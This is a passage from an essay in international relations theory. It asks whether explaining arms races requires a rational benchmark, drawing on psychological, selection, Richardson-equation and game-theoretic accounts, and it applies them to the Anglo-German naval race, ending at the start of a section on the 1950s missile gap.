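Mercer still relies on a benchmark when he says that a rational actor should not fight for its reputation, because that is a claim about what a rational actor would do. He has replaced one account of the best policy with another, which he thinks rests on better psychology.

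His argument that psychology can also explain success is mostly about emotion. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio studied a pathe called Elliot, who lost the capacity to feel after an operation for a brain tumour. Elliot kept his memory, language and intelligence but made one bad practical decision after another. Another of Damasio's patients spent nearly half an hour comparing two possible dates for his next appointment, and stopped only when told that the second was better. Patients with brain damage are very different from government cabinets, but these cases suggest that a person without emotions would be a poor model of rational choice.

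Mercer applies this to political trust. He regards trust as a belief that rests partly on feeling and goes beyond the evidence, and he distinguishes it from reliance, saying that he trusts his friends but relies on his car. On this view, a state that keeps an arms agreement only because inspectors would catch any cheating is not acting on trust. People who identify with the same group tend to trust one another, which helps them cooperate when each would gain by leaving the work to others. The same attachment makes them less willing to trust outsiders, which is a problem for rival states.

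Mercer supports his view with experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, which have found since the mid-1970s that people often cooperate. He says that those who "irrationally" cooperate commonly do better than those who "rationally" defect. Two cooperators do get more than two defectors, but a defector gets more than a cooperator against any given partner. So cooperators do better than defectors only if enough of them meet one another. Many players may also care what happens to their partners. In that case the experimenter's payoffs leave out part of what they want, and cooperation may be rational by their own preferences. Either way, "doing better" means getting more of what somebody wants, so Mercer's comparison already relies on a standard.

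Mercer calls an outcome accurate if the actor obtains a given end and mistaken if the actor does not. This definition sets an explicit standard, but it is different from the rational benchmark. To apply Mercer's standard, an analyst has to know what the actor wanted, but need not list the alternatives or reconstruct the evidence.

Suppose a government's evidence implies a 0.8 chance that its rival will show restraint, which makes restraint the better policy in the arming game. The government holds back, but the rival arms, and the government fails to get the security it wanted. Under Mercer's definition, the outcome is mistaken even though the government chose well. A second government has the same evidence but panics and arms. Its rival happens to arm too, so the weapons protect it, and the outcome is accurate despite the bad choice.

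Anyone who judges leaders' reasoning by results also risks arguing in a circle. Kahler (1998), in *Rationality in International Relations*, discusses the finding that policymakers interpret new information through old beliefs. Everyone has to do this to some extent, and it becomes irrational only when it shuts out contrary evidence. Kahler thinks it is very hard to tell when leaders have reached that point without looking at whether their policy turned out well.

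Kahler also revives an argument that Sidney Verba made in 1961. Verba noticed that many psychological critiques of rational models contain a rational benchmark, whether or not the critics say so, and thought the critics needed one to study departures from rationality systematically. In their study of Woodrow Wilson, for example, Alexander and Juliette George argue that his inner conflicts led to the needless defeat of the Treaty of Versailles. According to Kahler, this claim requires showing both that a more reasonable course would have had a different result and that Wilson's conduct failed to serve goals he had set himself.

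In work that Kahler also describes, Woosang Kim and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita asked whether the two sides in a crisis judged the chance of escalation differently, rather than whether leaders misjudged it. If one government puts the chance at 10 per cent and the other at 60, the gap may help explain what they did, whichever estimate was more accurate. This kind of explanation does not need a benchmark, but it cannot be used to attribute the crisis to either side's misperception.

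### Behavioural research since Mercer

Research on how political leaders and voters actually make decisions has grown a good deal since Mercer wrote. Kertzer and Tingley (2018), in *Political Psychology in International Relations*, find that scholars are now less likely to caricature psychology as a "theory of errors", defined only by contrast with a rational baseline. They attribute this partly to psychological assumptions having become respectable in economics.

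Much of the newer work compares decision makers with each other rather than with an ideal. *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*, by Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues, starts from the American invasion of Iraq. The Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq, but Bush and his officials held very different beliefs, which they think had profound effects. A historian can use those beliefs to explain why only the Bush administration invaded, without deciding whether invading was wise. But the paper also calls the invasion ill planned, which implies a comparison with better planning, so it does use a benchmark there.

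These explanations are admittedly hard to extend from individuals to states, because a group may amplify its members' biases, or its institutions may correct them by making sure leaders hear competing views.

The evidence also tends to come from people who do not order weapons. Kertzer and Tingley looked at how authors classified their submissions to *International Studies Quarterly* between 2013 and early 2017. Among those classed as political psychology, 30 per cent used experiments, compared with 4 per cent of all submissions. Over a third dealt with public opinion, compared with 6 per cent overall. Experiments on the public can show how voters react to a rival's build-up, but voters are only one influence on a cabinet.

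Davis (2022), in *Better than a bet*, asks when theorists should assume that leaders are rational and when they should build on psychological findings instead. He thinks the assumption of rationality is most reasonable in a few conditions:

- Competition is so severe that mistakes threaten survival.
- Information is cheap, and decision makers agree about what causes what.
- Domestic institutions correct the biases of individuals.

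Psychological assumptions suit isolated encounters where survival is not at stake and information is scarce or ambiguous. Most arms races meet only some of these conditions. The rivals compete for years over their safety, but each hides much of what the other would need to know. An analyst might therefore have to switch assumptions partway through a race, for instance when spies or satellites make the rival's forces easier to count.

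Davis wants theories to predict what people are likely to do, not to serve as a standard for measuring deviations, and he thinks psychological theories can do this as well as rational ones. His example is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. According to this theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Davis deduces that threats should work less well on a state that fears losing what it has than on one that wants more.

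A calculation with invented numbers shows how prospect theory could explain a build-up. Suppose restraint leaves a state with a relative strength of 4 for certain. A build-up leaves it with 8 if the rival gives up and 0 if the rival overtakes it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose also that the state values a gain at the square root of its size and a loss at minus twice the square root of its size.

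If the leaders measure from 0, every result is a gain or no change. Restraint is worth 2 and the build-up about 1.4, so they hold back. If they measure from 8, perhaps because their state was that strong until recently, every result is a loss or no change. Restraint is now worth −4 and the build-up about −2.8, so they arm.

The options are identical in the two cases, so only the reference point explains why one set of leaders arms and the other does not. The average strength is 4 under either policy, and the calculation does not show that either choice is a mistake. A benchmark enters only if someone adds a demand for coherence, that leaders should make the same choice however they look at the same results. The explanation's weak point is that, as Kahler complains, prospect theory does not explain where reference points come from. Unless the records show what the leaders were comparing their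 position with, a historian can pick whichever reference point fits what they did.

### Selection and imitation

Kenneth Waltz tried to explain international politics without assuming that anybody chooses well. Mearsheimer quotes him as saying, "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality." Waltz relied instead on selection, in which states that follow successful practices tend to rise to the top and the others decline.

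Davis compares this with Milton Friedman's argument about firms. In a competitive enough market, economists can treat firms as if they maximised profits, because firms that did not would go bankrupt. The managers need not calculate anything. Similarly, states might arm out of habit, pride or superstition, but if the poorly armed ones disappear, the survivors will look as though they had all planned sensibly.

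Selection of this kind works by eliminating states, and Fearon objects that few states die. Davis cites research by Tanisha Fazal showing that the death rate has varied greatly over time and that most deaths come in clusters. He thinks the more likely explanation is that anarchy is much more dangerous in some periods than in others, because large numbers of states are unlikely to periodically become worse at surviving.

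Networks of castles once protected small European states, because an attacker had to starve the castles out one by one. Between about 1450 and 1550, better cannon could breach the walls, which favoured the larger armies of centralised states, and the number of small independent states fell sharply. Selection may well explain why the survivors had modern artillery. But when the danger is milder, a state can spend too much or too little on arms for decades and still survive. Kahler adds that nobody has shown that rational states survive more often than others. Psychological research suggests that states often reason badly, with mixed consequences for their survival.

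Even severe selection leaves much of a race unexplained. It can explain why most surviving states are well armed, but not why one of them ordered more guns in a particular year. The state must decide on that order before its rivals can eliminate it for choosing badly.

States can also adapt by copying one another. Kahler notes that Waltz gave a role to socialisation, through which states come to behave alike, but gave selection "central importance" when answering a critic. Imitation works faster than selection and does not require any state to be eliminated, so it is the better candidate for explaining why rivals buy the same weapons. But a state that wants to copy success has to decide which states are successful and why. It may buy battleships because a great power has them, when the great power owes its strength to its factories. An analyst can explain the purchase by imitation alone,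 but she needs a view of what the battleships were good for before she can say that the state learned the wrong lesson.

A "successful practice" also requires a standard. If a practice counts as successful because the states that followed it survived, then the claim that successful practices help states survive is true by definition. Waltz needs an independent account of which policies work, and Mearsheimer finds one in what he calls the baseline of Waltz's theory. In this baseline, a sensible state tries to be somewhat stronger than its potential rivals and responds to a threatening power by arming or finding allies. It does not try to dominate its region, because the other powers would combine to stop it. Waltz also believes that war has seldom been worthwhile since 1789, so if all the great powers followed the baseline, they would rarely fight.

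Mearsheimer infers that the great powers in Waltz's account must frequently be reckless, since they have fought often. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions, contrary to the baseline. Waltz accepts that his theory cannot explain what individual states do. He says that would take a separate theory of foreign policy, largely about domestic politics. His own theory is supposed to explain outcomes, such as why balances of power keep forming.

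Mearsheimer doubts that a theory can explain outcomes if it cannot explain the behaviour that produces them. Foolish states may be slow to see a threat, or may side with the aggressor for a share of the spoils. In the 1930s Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to balance effectively against Germany. A coalition eventually defeated Hitler, but Mearsheimer thinks Hitler came close to knocking the Soviet Union out of the war in 1941, which would have given him control of Europe. Mearsheimer concludes that Waltz's theory may be most useful as advice on how states should behave.

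A follower of Waltz can say without a benchmark that rivals' forces tend to rise together, but this tells us little about any particular race. The follower has to use a rational benchmark, much as Glaser does, to add that one rival armed recklessly.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and a pioneer of weather forecasting, described an arms race with a pair of equations in which nobody deliberates. He said they showed what people would do if they did not stop to think. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of arms that two states have. Then:

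*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The numbers *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead each state to arm even if the other had no weapons.

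The arsenals stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which happens at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*). The race settles at these levels if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning the burdens outweigh the reactions.

If *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* are all 1 and *k* and *l* are 0.5, then *ab* is 1, *kl* is 0.25, and each side settles at 1.5/0.75, or 2. If both sides start with no weapons, they stay equal, and each arsenal grows at the rate 1 − 0.5*x*. The rate is 1 at the start, falls to 0.5 when each side has 1 unit of arms, and reaches zero at 2 units.

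If *k* and *l* are raised to 2, *kl* is 4 and the formulas give −1 for each side, which is not a possible quantity of weapons. Starting from nothing, each arsenal now grows at the rate *x* + 1, so it grows faster as it gets larger. Each side has about 1.7 units after one period, 6.4 after two and 19.1 after three. In practice the growth would end when a state ran out of money or the two sides made an agreement or went to war.

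When reactions are this strong, the starting point can also determine whether states race or disarm. Suppose the states feel goodwill instead of grievance, so that *g* and *h* are −1. Each arsenal then changes at the rate *x* − 1. With these same attitudes, two states that both start with 2 units will race without limit, while two that both start with half a unit will disarm.

These calculations don't show whether either state ought to have armed. The reason is clearer if we rewrite the first equation as *dx/dt* = *a*(*T* − *x*), where *T* is (*ky* + *g*)/*a*. In this form, the state moves towards a target, *T*. With the original grievances, the target is half the rival's arms plus 1 when *k* is 0.5, and twice the rival's arms plus 1 when *k* is 2.

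A general staff might want twice its rival's forces because it is careful and its border is hard to defend, or because it is frightened, when half would be enough. Both would produce the same curve. If each state has a good reason to want twice what the other has, the race escalates without limit even though neither has misjudged its needs, because no pair of arsenals can satisfy both.

The equations can nevertheless show how much a stronger reaction adds to a race. If only *k* changes, from 0.5 to 1.5, in the version that settles at 2 units for each side, the first state's arsenal grows by 8 units, to 10, and its rival's grows by 4, to 6. This comparison uses the state's earlier reaction as its baseline. The analyst needs the rational benchmark only to call the new reaction excessive.

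Richardson's model also doesn't explain *k*. A historian who found that *k* had tripled would want to know why. The cause might be a new offensive weapon, bias among intelligence analysts or pressure from shipbuilders. She would then have to decide whether the stronger reaction made sense, so the model postpones the question of a benchmark.

### Deliberation as the test

Mearsheimer and Rosato keep the word "rational" but apply it to how a government reaches a policy. Gluck sets out three ways a government can pass their test of deliberation. Its officials may hold the same theory and favour the same policy from the start, they may disagree at first and reach agreement through debate, or they may go on disagreeing until a final decision maker settles the matter. A government fails if officials silence or coerce one another, lie, or withhold information.

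The test counts immediate agreement as deliberation, which is odd, because the main point of open debate is to expose assumptions that everybody in the room shares. This matters for arms races. If all the members of a cabinet believe from the start that the rival is bent on conquest, and see no need to discuss it, they pass the test as long as their belief comes from a credible theory.

Mearsheimer and Rosato reject the usual test of rationality, whether leaders weigh how likely and how desirable each outcome is. They think nobody can work out how likely outcomes are in foreign policy. Gluck replies that the United States plainly has better reason to prepare for a terrorist attack than for a British landing in Massachusetts. His reply is persuasive for arms races, because a government that could not estimate its rival's intentions would have no basis for deciding how much to build.

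Their main evidence that states are usually rational is ten decisions that many people have called irrational but that they judge rational. They also discuss four that they accept as irrational. The French case illustrates Gluck's complaint that their histories are too thin. After the Munich crisis of 1938, France set out to deter Germany and ally itself with the Soviet Union, as realist theory recommends. But this does not show that French leaders reasoned as realists, or rule out that the prime minister, Édouard Daladier, strong-armed those who disagreed.

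In its account of the American escalation in Vietnam, the book reports that advisers met President Johnson but gives almost no detail about what they discussed. On Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Gluck cites evidence that officials did not tell Putin what he needed to hear, and that he ignored unwelcome advice when he got it. If historians may infer that leaders held a theory because their policy fits it, very few governments will fail the test.

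Mearsheimer and Rosato's test is also a benchmark of a kind, since it sets a standard for how governments ought to decide, but it does not show what they would have decided if they had met that standard. Suppose an admiral hides reports that the rival has stopped building, and the cabinet orders sixty ships. The decision was irrational by their test. But to blame the build-up on the admiral, a historian has to estimate how many ships the cabinet would have ordered if it had seen the reports. It might still have ordered sixty as a precaution.

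### Why this rather than that?

Someone who asks why the cabinet ordered missiles may want to know why it ordered missiles rather than bombers, or why it ordered them this year rather than last. Such questions are contrastive, meaning that they have the form "why this rather than that?", and the right answer depends on the alternative.

Much of the disagreement over benchmarks comes from confusing two contrastive questions. The first is why a government armed rather than not. A historian may be able to answer it by pointing to fear of the rival, a wish for status, pressure from a navy lobby or the momentum of a weapons programme. She has to show that the government would have held back without this cause, but she does not have to rank the two policies. The second question is why the government armed rather than do what would have served it better. This assumes that something would have served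 it better, and she needs a benchmark to establish that.

The fearful cabinet in the arming game shows the difference between explaining why ministers armed and explaining why they failed to do what served them better. If the evidence favoured restraint, their fear explains both. If the evidence favoured arming, fear may still explain why they armed, but there is no failure to explain because arming was the better choice.

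Even explaining why a government armed at all can involve an assumption of rationality. A historian who answers only that the rival was dangerous assumes that the government noticed the danger and responded sensibly. An explanation based on the government's beliefs makes a weaker assumption, which Mercer illustrates with a man called Bob who goes to the opera. We say that Bob wanted to hear an opera and believed he would hear one there. If we learn that he wanted to hear jazz, we either call him irrational or revise our view of what he wanted or believed. Historians reason similarly when they have few records and infer from an order for missiles that the ministers feared the rival. They assume that the ministers acted sensibly given their own aims and beliefs, whether or not the evidence justified the fear.

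The distinction has practical consequences. If fear made the cabinet arm rather than hold back, relieving the fear should lead it to build fewer missiles. But whether the country would be safer with fewer missiles depends on what the rival would do, which a study of the cabinet's fears cannot show.

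## The Anglo-German naval race, 1898–1912

Between 1898 and 1912 Germany built a battle fleet to put pressure on Britain, but Britain built more ships. Because the fleet gained Germany so little, historians have looked for its causes in domestic politics, national pride and mutual fear as well as in strategy.

In June 1897 Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, soon to head the Imperial Navy Office, wrote a memorandum naming England as Germany's most dangerous naval enemy. He wanted a fleet that would serve as a "political power factor" against England. The historian Matthew Seligmann opens his account of the race in *Arms Races in International Politics*, edited by Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson (2016), with this memorandum.

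Germany's first navy law, passed in 1898, provided for 19 battleships and 42 cruisers, according to Echevarria (2015) in *Strategy and Arms Races*. A second law in 1900 raised the target to 38 battleships, including two flagships, and 45 cruisers, and allowed seventeen years to build them.

Tirpitz thought Germany needed only two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. Under his "risk theory", Britain might still win a battle, but it could lose so many ships that its overseas interests would be in danger. He expected the British to share bases and markets with Germany rather than take that risk.

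In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a turbine-driven battleship with ten 12-inch guns, when a modern battleship usually had four. It made every earlier battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Germany began building the new type as well. According to the historian Dirk Bönker in *The Making of a Naval Race* (1914-1918-online), Germany's building rate was three large ships a year under a law of 1906 and four under a law of 1908.

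By 1909 many people in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster. The government responded to this "navy scare" by ordering eight capital ships in one year, and it raised new taxes in the People's Budget. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to explore an agreement. Bönker thinks such talks never had a chance, because neither government would accept terms that put it at a disadvantage and Tirpitz could block any compromise. Germany passed one more navy law that year, but it had already begun moving money from the navy to the army. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought-type ships built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

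### What a rational Germany would have built

An unsigned essay on the site Weapons and Warfare objects that it is unfair to condemn German policy without naming the alternatives open to Berlin. This is a demand for a benchmark, and in this case we can provide one. Tirpitz said his goal was influence over Britain in peacetime. Germany also needed to be safe at home, and we know a good deal about what its leaders could have known.

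Britain was an island that depended on imported food, so it could put naval spending first. Germany could not, because it had to be ready to fight on land against France and Russia, which had been allies since the early 1890s. Britain had also shown how it would respond to a challenge. In 1889 it formally adopted the "two-power standard", promising to keep a navy at least as strong as the next two combined. When France and Russia spent more in reply, Britain enlarged its own programme and stayed ahead of them both for the rest of the century.

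If Britain responded in a similar way, the shipbuilding that the risk theory called for could leave Germany relatively weaker. Suppose Germany has 20 capital ships and Britain has 30, the ratio Tirpitz wanted. If Germany builds ten more and Britain builds two for each of them, the totals become 30 and 50, and Germany falls from two-thirds of British strength to three-fifths. With this two-for-one response, each new German ship weakens Germany relative to Britain as long as Germany has more than half as many ships. In 1908 Lord Esher, a courtier who lobbied for the armed forces, publicly called for two British ships for every German one. According to Seligmann, Britain was consistently able to authorise twice as many new ships as Germany after the 1909 budget.

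Tirpitz had reasons to think Germany could compete cheaply. Britain had to keep many of its battleships on distant stations. German ships would fight only in the North Sea, so they could do without long range and comfortable quarters. Since their main purpose was political, they did not have to be ready for battle all year, and they could carry smaller guns.

All this assumed that Britain would compete only in numbers of battleships. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became the Royal Navy's professional head in 1904, competed in readiness and quality as well. His approach to ship design, which he called "plunging", was to wait until rivals had committed to a design and then build something much better. Older British ships lost value too, but Britain could replace them faster than anyone else. The price of a German battleship rose from 24 million marks to 45 million. The German naval budget more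 than doubled between 1905 and 1914, while the British one rose by about a third over roughly the same years.

Echevarria and Seligmann differ on how much of this Berlin could have foreseen. Echevarria considers Tirpitz's faith in German industry reasonable, since the German economy was growing faster than Britain's and Britain had just paid for an expensive war in South Africa. Tirpitz also assumed that Britain would not ally itself with another naval power. But Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and reached an understanding with Russia in 1907, after Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet. These events freed British ships for the North Sea, and nobody could have counted on them in 1898. Seligmann is more critical of Tirpitz and thinks Britain would probably have won even a contest in numbers alone, because it had just won one against France and Russia.

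The benchmark therefore changes with the date. In 1898 building the fleet was a poor gamble, but perhaps not an absurd one. By 1908 Germany knew about the Dreadnought, the British agreements with Japan and Russia, and the loss of the Russian fleet, yet that year it decided to build faster. On the evidence available then, a rational Germany would have stopped at a fleet that could defend its coast, spent the savings on its army, and offered Britain this limit in return for whatever colonial or diplomatic concessions it could get.

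Even if Germany insisted on preparing for a war with Britain, arming its many merchant ships to attack British trade around the world was a better option than building battleships. Naval officers in both countries considered this option at the time. Rear Admiral Edmond Slade, a former head of British naval intelligence, feared that Germany would do it. The German Admiralty Staff thought the idea promising, but Tirpitz released as little money for it as he could.

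The German navy was one of the cases in Glaser's 2004 article, nearly all of which he judged suboptimal. The fleet fails by his standard because it added nothing to Germany's strength against France and Russia and helped to turn Britain into an enemy. Seligmann applies a similar standard. He quotes Mearsheimer's claim that states do not start arms races that are unlikely to improve their position, and he thinks Germany started one.

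Mearsheimer himself agrees about this case. He and Rosato judge a state's rationality by how it reaches decisions, and in *How States Think* they list the German bid for naval parity among their few examples of irrational policy. They trace such failures to powerful individuals who override collective deliberation. A reviewer for the Independent Institute replies that all action is rational by definition. On that view, Mearsheimer and Rosato can say only that they would not have chosen Tirpitz's policy in his place.

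The reply is not strong, because the critics are judging Tirpitz by his own goals, and his policy failed to meet them. Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the German chancellor, wrote in 1914, "The English can, and always will be able to build twice what we can." In May, Tirpitz's deputy, Eduard Capelle, drafted a note conceding that British shipbuilding had endangered the whole foundation of the fleet policy.

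### Industry, landowners and the cost to everyone else

The best-known domestic explanation goes back to a 1930 study of the fleet by the German historian Eckart Kehr. Germany was an advanced industrial country, but its political system still favoured an older elite, especially the Junkers, the landowning aristocracy east of the Elbe. Historians who follow Kehr think the fleet protected this system by giving steelmakers such as Krupp and the industrial middle class a stake in the regime, and by appealing to the patriotism of workers who might otherwise have opposed it. The landowners had little use for battleships, but in Kehr's account they accepted them in return for higher tariffs on imported grain.

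Such bargains, known as logrolling, are central to Jack Snyder's theory of interest groups in *Myths of Empire* (1991). Battleships antagonised Britain, grain tariffs antagonised Russia, and the army's offensive war plans threatened France. Germany might have coped with any one of these policies, but the coalition adopted all of them and the country ended up surrounded by enemies. The groups also spread strategic myths, such as the belief that threats make rivals give way, to persuade everyone else that the policies served the nation.

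Some invented numbers show which parts of this explanation need a benchmark. Each number is a group's gain or loss compared with having neither the fleet nor the tariff.

| | Industry | Landowners | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Grain tariff | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Both | +2 | +2 | −6 |

Industry and the landowners would each oppose the other's project if it came up alone, but both gain from the package. If together they control enough votes, the package passes. A historian can explain that vote without knowing whether the fleet was good for Germany. She can work from the columns for industry and the landowners, using party records and letters to show what each side wanted.

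The claim that the fleet was self-defeating for Germany depends on the last column. The loss of 3 that the fleet imposes on everyone else does not appear in the records of the bargain. Estimating it requires a benchmark, which is an account of how Britain would respond to the fleet and how Germany would have fared without it. If that benchmark were wrong and Britain had been likely to give way, the fleet might have benefited most Germans, and the same bargain between industry and landowners would look like skilful politics that served the country.

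Snyder's argument can also mean that the policy was self-defeating for the coalition itself, since the landowners and industrialists suffered badly from the war and the revolution that followed. That reading needs a different benchmark, and the historian has to show that these groups could have foreseen the danger and had a better way to protect their position.

The theory helps to explain why the navy laws passed. It does much less to explain why Tirpitz aimed the fleet at Britain, because a programme directed against France and Russia could have given Krupp similar orders. The change of priorities in the winter of 1911–12 is also hard for it to explain. In his own chapter of the same volume, Stevenson notes that Krupp made higher profits on naval guns than on land artillery, but the government still moved money to the army after a humiliating crisis over Morocco. If industry had controlled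 armaments policy, the navy should have kept its priority.

Domestic politics did limit what Germany could afford. Britain paid for its ships by broadening its tax base, but Bönker reports that structural political obstacles in Germany made it increasingly hard to raise new revenue. A prudent government would have considered this limit when deciding whether to start an expensive race, so it belongs in the rational benchmark as well as in the explanation of why the policy failed.

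### The wish to count as a world power

Other scholars think Germany wanted the fleet for what it would show about Germany. *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations* (Murray, 2019) compares Germany's rise with that of the United States. According to Spoolstra's (2020) summary of a talk by Murray, she argues that rising powers are deeply insecure about their social standing. A state becomes a great power only when the existing great powers treat it as one, and a rising state fears they will refuse. It tries to assert the identity it wants by speaking out on world affairs, claiming a sphere of influence, and acquiring "signature" weapons that people associate with great powers.

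In the 1900s the battleship was a symbol of national prestige. After Brazil ordered three modern battleships from British yards in 1906, Argentina and Chile each ordered two. Stevenson attributes these purchases partly to prestige and partly to a wish for more diplomatic influence. Echevarria thinks Britain had unintentionally encouraged the fashion. Its 1889 naval programme set a standard meant to discourage competitors, but it also made owning a large fleet more prestigious. In both Britain and Germany, huge crowds watched fleet reviews and ship launches, and political parties came to treat a first-rate navy as the mark of a strong nation.

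If Germany wanted recognition, the benchmark should test whether the fleet was a good way to win it. Britain's recognition mattered most, and a fleet stationed across the North Sea and designed to frighten the British was an odd way to win their respect. Murray's chapter on the outcome is called "Recognition Refused". A colonial settlement or a naval agreement between equals might have worked better. The fleet can therefore look like a mistake under a status explanation just as easily as under a security explanation.

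Murray also argues that whether a rising state threatens the existing order depends partly on how others see it. Britain accommodated the United States, which was also building a modern navy, but treated Germany's ambitions as a challenge. On this account, Britain's refusal to grant Germany recognition helped to turn it into the dangerous power that Britain already believed it to be. Changing the goal in a benchmark does not capture this claim, because a benchmark takes a state's goals as given and so cannot explain how contact with other states forms them. A benchmark also cannot explain why people saw battleships, rather than railways or universities, as the sign of a great power.

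The contrast with the United States has a simpler explanation, however. American ships were an ocean away, while German battleships had a short range and were based just across the North Sea, so it was hard to see whom they were meant to fight if not the British.

A quarrel inside the German government gives some evidence about whether Germany built its fleet for status. Someone who buys ships for prestige should want the largest and most modern ones. Tirpitz preferred to have more ships, even if British ships were bigger and better armed. Kaiser Wilhelm II complained about this for years, and in 1912 he protested, "Only the best and newest weapons are good enough for my fleet." The status explanation fits the Kaiser's attitude well but fits Tirpitz's poorly, and Tirpitz usually got his way about what to build. He accepted less impressive ships to reach a numerical ratio that he thought would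 change British policy.

### Fear without bias

Psychological theories attribute growing suspicion between rivals to biased thinking. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, shows that suspicion can grow without bias. In his model, each of two states is either security-seeking or greedy, and neither knows which the other is. Each receives private intelligence about the other that is more likely to be right than wrong. A security-seeking state may therefore be trusting or fearful, depending on the intelligence it receives. Each state decides whether to build arms, observes what the other has done and revises its beliefs.

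In one equilibrium of the model, greedy states and fearful security seekers build, while trusting security seekers hold back. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no state can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose Britain thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Germany is greedy, and that half of all security-seeking states in Germany's position would be fearful enough to build. In 100 such cases, Germany would build out of greed in 40 and out of fear in 30. If Britain sees Germany building ships, it should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that Germany is greedy from 40 per cent to 40 in 70, or about 57 per cent. If Germany does not build, Britain should lower that estimate to zero.

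British suspicion rises in this example although nobody has reasoned badly. To show that bias also played a part, a historian would have to use the calculation as a benchmark for beliefs and show that the British became more suspicious than the evidence justified, for instance that they moved from 40 per cent to 80 instead of 57.

In the model, a state can also reassure its rival by not building, provided that this is risky enough militarily to deter a greedy state from doing the same but not so risky that even a peaceful state won't dare. Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which racing is especially expensive and war especially damaging, are the most likely to reassure this way. Germany was weaker at sea and found the race hard to pay for. Deciding not to build faster in 1908 would have reduced its security only slightly, because its survival depended on the army, but it would have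 meant giving up some of the naval strength that an ambitious Germany wanted.

In a conversation that the *Daily Telegraph* published in 1908, the Kaiser instead offered a verbal assurance that the German fleet was meant for use against Japan. A greedy state could have said the same thing just as easily, so the British had no reason to be reassured, and the interview made relations worse.

Kydd's model explains Britain's response better than it explains Germany's original decision to build. Tirpitz began building to change Britain's behaviour to Germany's advantage, not because he had misread a British build-up or received alarming intelligence. That makes Germany at least partly greedy in the model's sense. If so, the British were right to become more suspicious, and better understanding between the two sides would not have removed the cause of the race.

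Fear came later on the German side. Germans had some reason to fear a surprise attack, but their country had exposed itself to one by building a fleet that threatened Britain and was often unready to fight. Most German sailors were conscripts who served for three years, and a large share of them left every autumn. Fleet commanders complained that their ships were ready for war only four months of the year. Arthur Lee, a member of the British Admiralty, caused consternation in Germany when he boasted in public that the Royal Navy would strike before the other side had read that war had begun.

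### Motives and perceptions in the archives

Seligmann does not rule out any of the usual explanations of the German programme, and he allows a role for the Kaiser's enthusiasm, Tirpitz's wish to build up his own department, and domestic politics. But he judges that, on current research, the desire for political leverage in peacetime seems to have been the most influential motive for the people who drove the programme and for many of their supporters. The best-supported explanation is therefore that Germany had a definite foreign-policy goal and chose a bad way to pursue it. Domestic bargains and the desire for status helped win political and public support for the ships.

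Research on Britain has changed historians' account of the race more. Bönker reports that historians of Germany still stress how serious the challenge was, while many historians of the Royal Navy now play down its importance to British policy. Until well after 1906, British planners worried more about France and Russia, and about protecting the whole empire at an affordable cost. Germany became a main concern only after its naval laws of 1906 and 1908. This delay counts against a mechanical theory such as Richardson's, in which each side's arms directly increase the other's. The British responded to what they thought the German ships were for and to who else might threaten them.

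British admirals were also less frightened than the scare of 1909 might suggest. Seligmann finds that they widely expected the German battle fleet either to stay in harbour or to lose. Their war plans included attacks on German merchant shipping, partly to provoke the fleet into coming out. Slade believed that Britain could easily keep enough ships at home, and he worried about trade instead. Sir John Jellicoe was one of the few dissenters. In 1914 he compared ships by size rather than by guns and warned that the British ones might not be superior. Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, rejected the comparison.

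The exception came in early 1912. Churchill was planning to cut naval spending when he learned what the new German law contained. Its few extra battleships worried him less than its 15,000 additional officers and men, who would have kept most of the German fleet ready for war all year. He dropped the cuts. By 1914, when it was clear that Germany could not find enough engineers and petty officers, he reduced the planned British increase to match. A government driven by panic or controlled by its shipbuilders would be unlikely to have adjusted its plans so closely to German strength.

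Germany's original error is easier to understand than its refusal to correct it. According to Bönker, clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost at once that Britain would win, but German naval leaders struggled to admit it until 1914. Tirpitz had staked his career on the fleet, and its goal seems to have changed as the original one became unattainable. For years he had argued against any foreign policy that might lead to war, because he needed two decades of peace to finish building. But in an October 1913 speech that Seligmann quotes, he argued that honour required a great nation to risk ruin in pursuit of its highest aim rather than tamely give up its future. By then he had largely stopped justifying the fleet as leverage over Britain, and his argument was close to the concern for standing that Murray describes.

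## The missile gap and the American missile build-up, 1957–1967

The American error of the late 1950s is easier to check than Tirpitz's misjudgment of how Britain would respond to his fleet, because it concerned a number. After 1957 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap". In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 new Minuteman missiles in place.

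People who call this build-up a mistake may mean that the government held a false belief about Soviet missiles. A historian tests that charge against the facts. They may instead mean that the government drew a biased inference, believing more than its evidence supported. A historian tests that against the evidence available at the time. Or they may mean that the policy did not fit the government's own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were true. A historian tests that by checking whether the policy made sense given the government's beliefs and goals.

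### Forecasts after Sputnik

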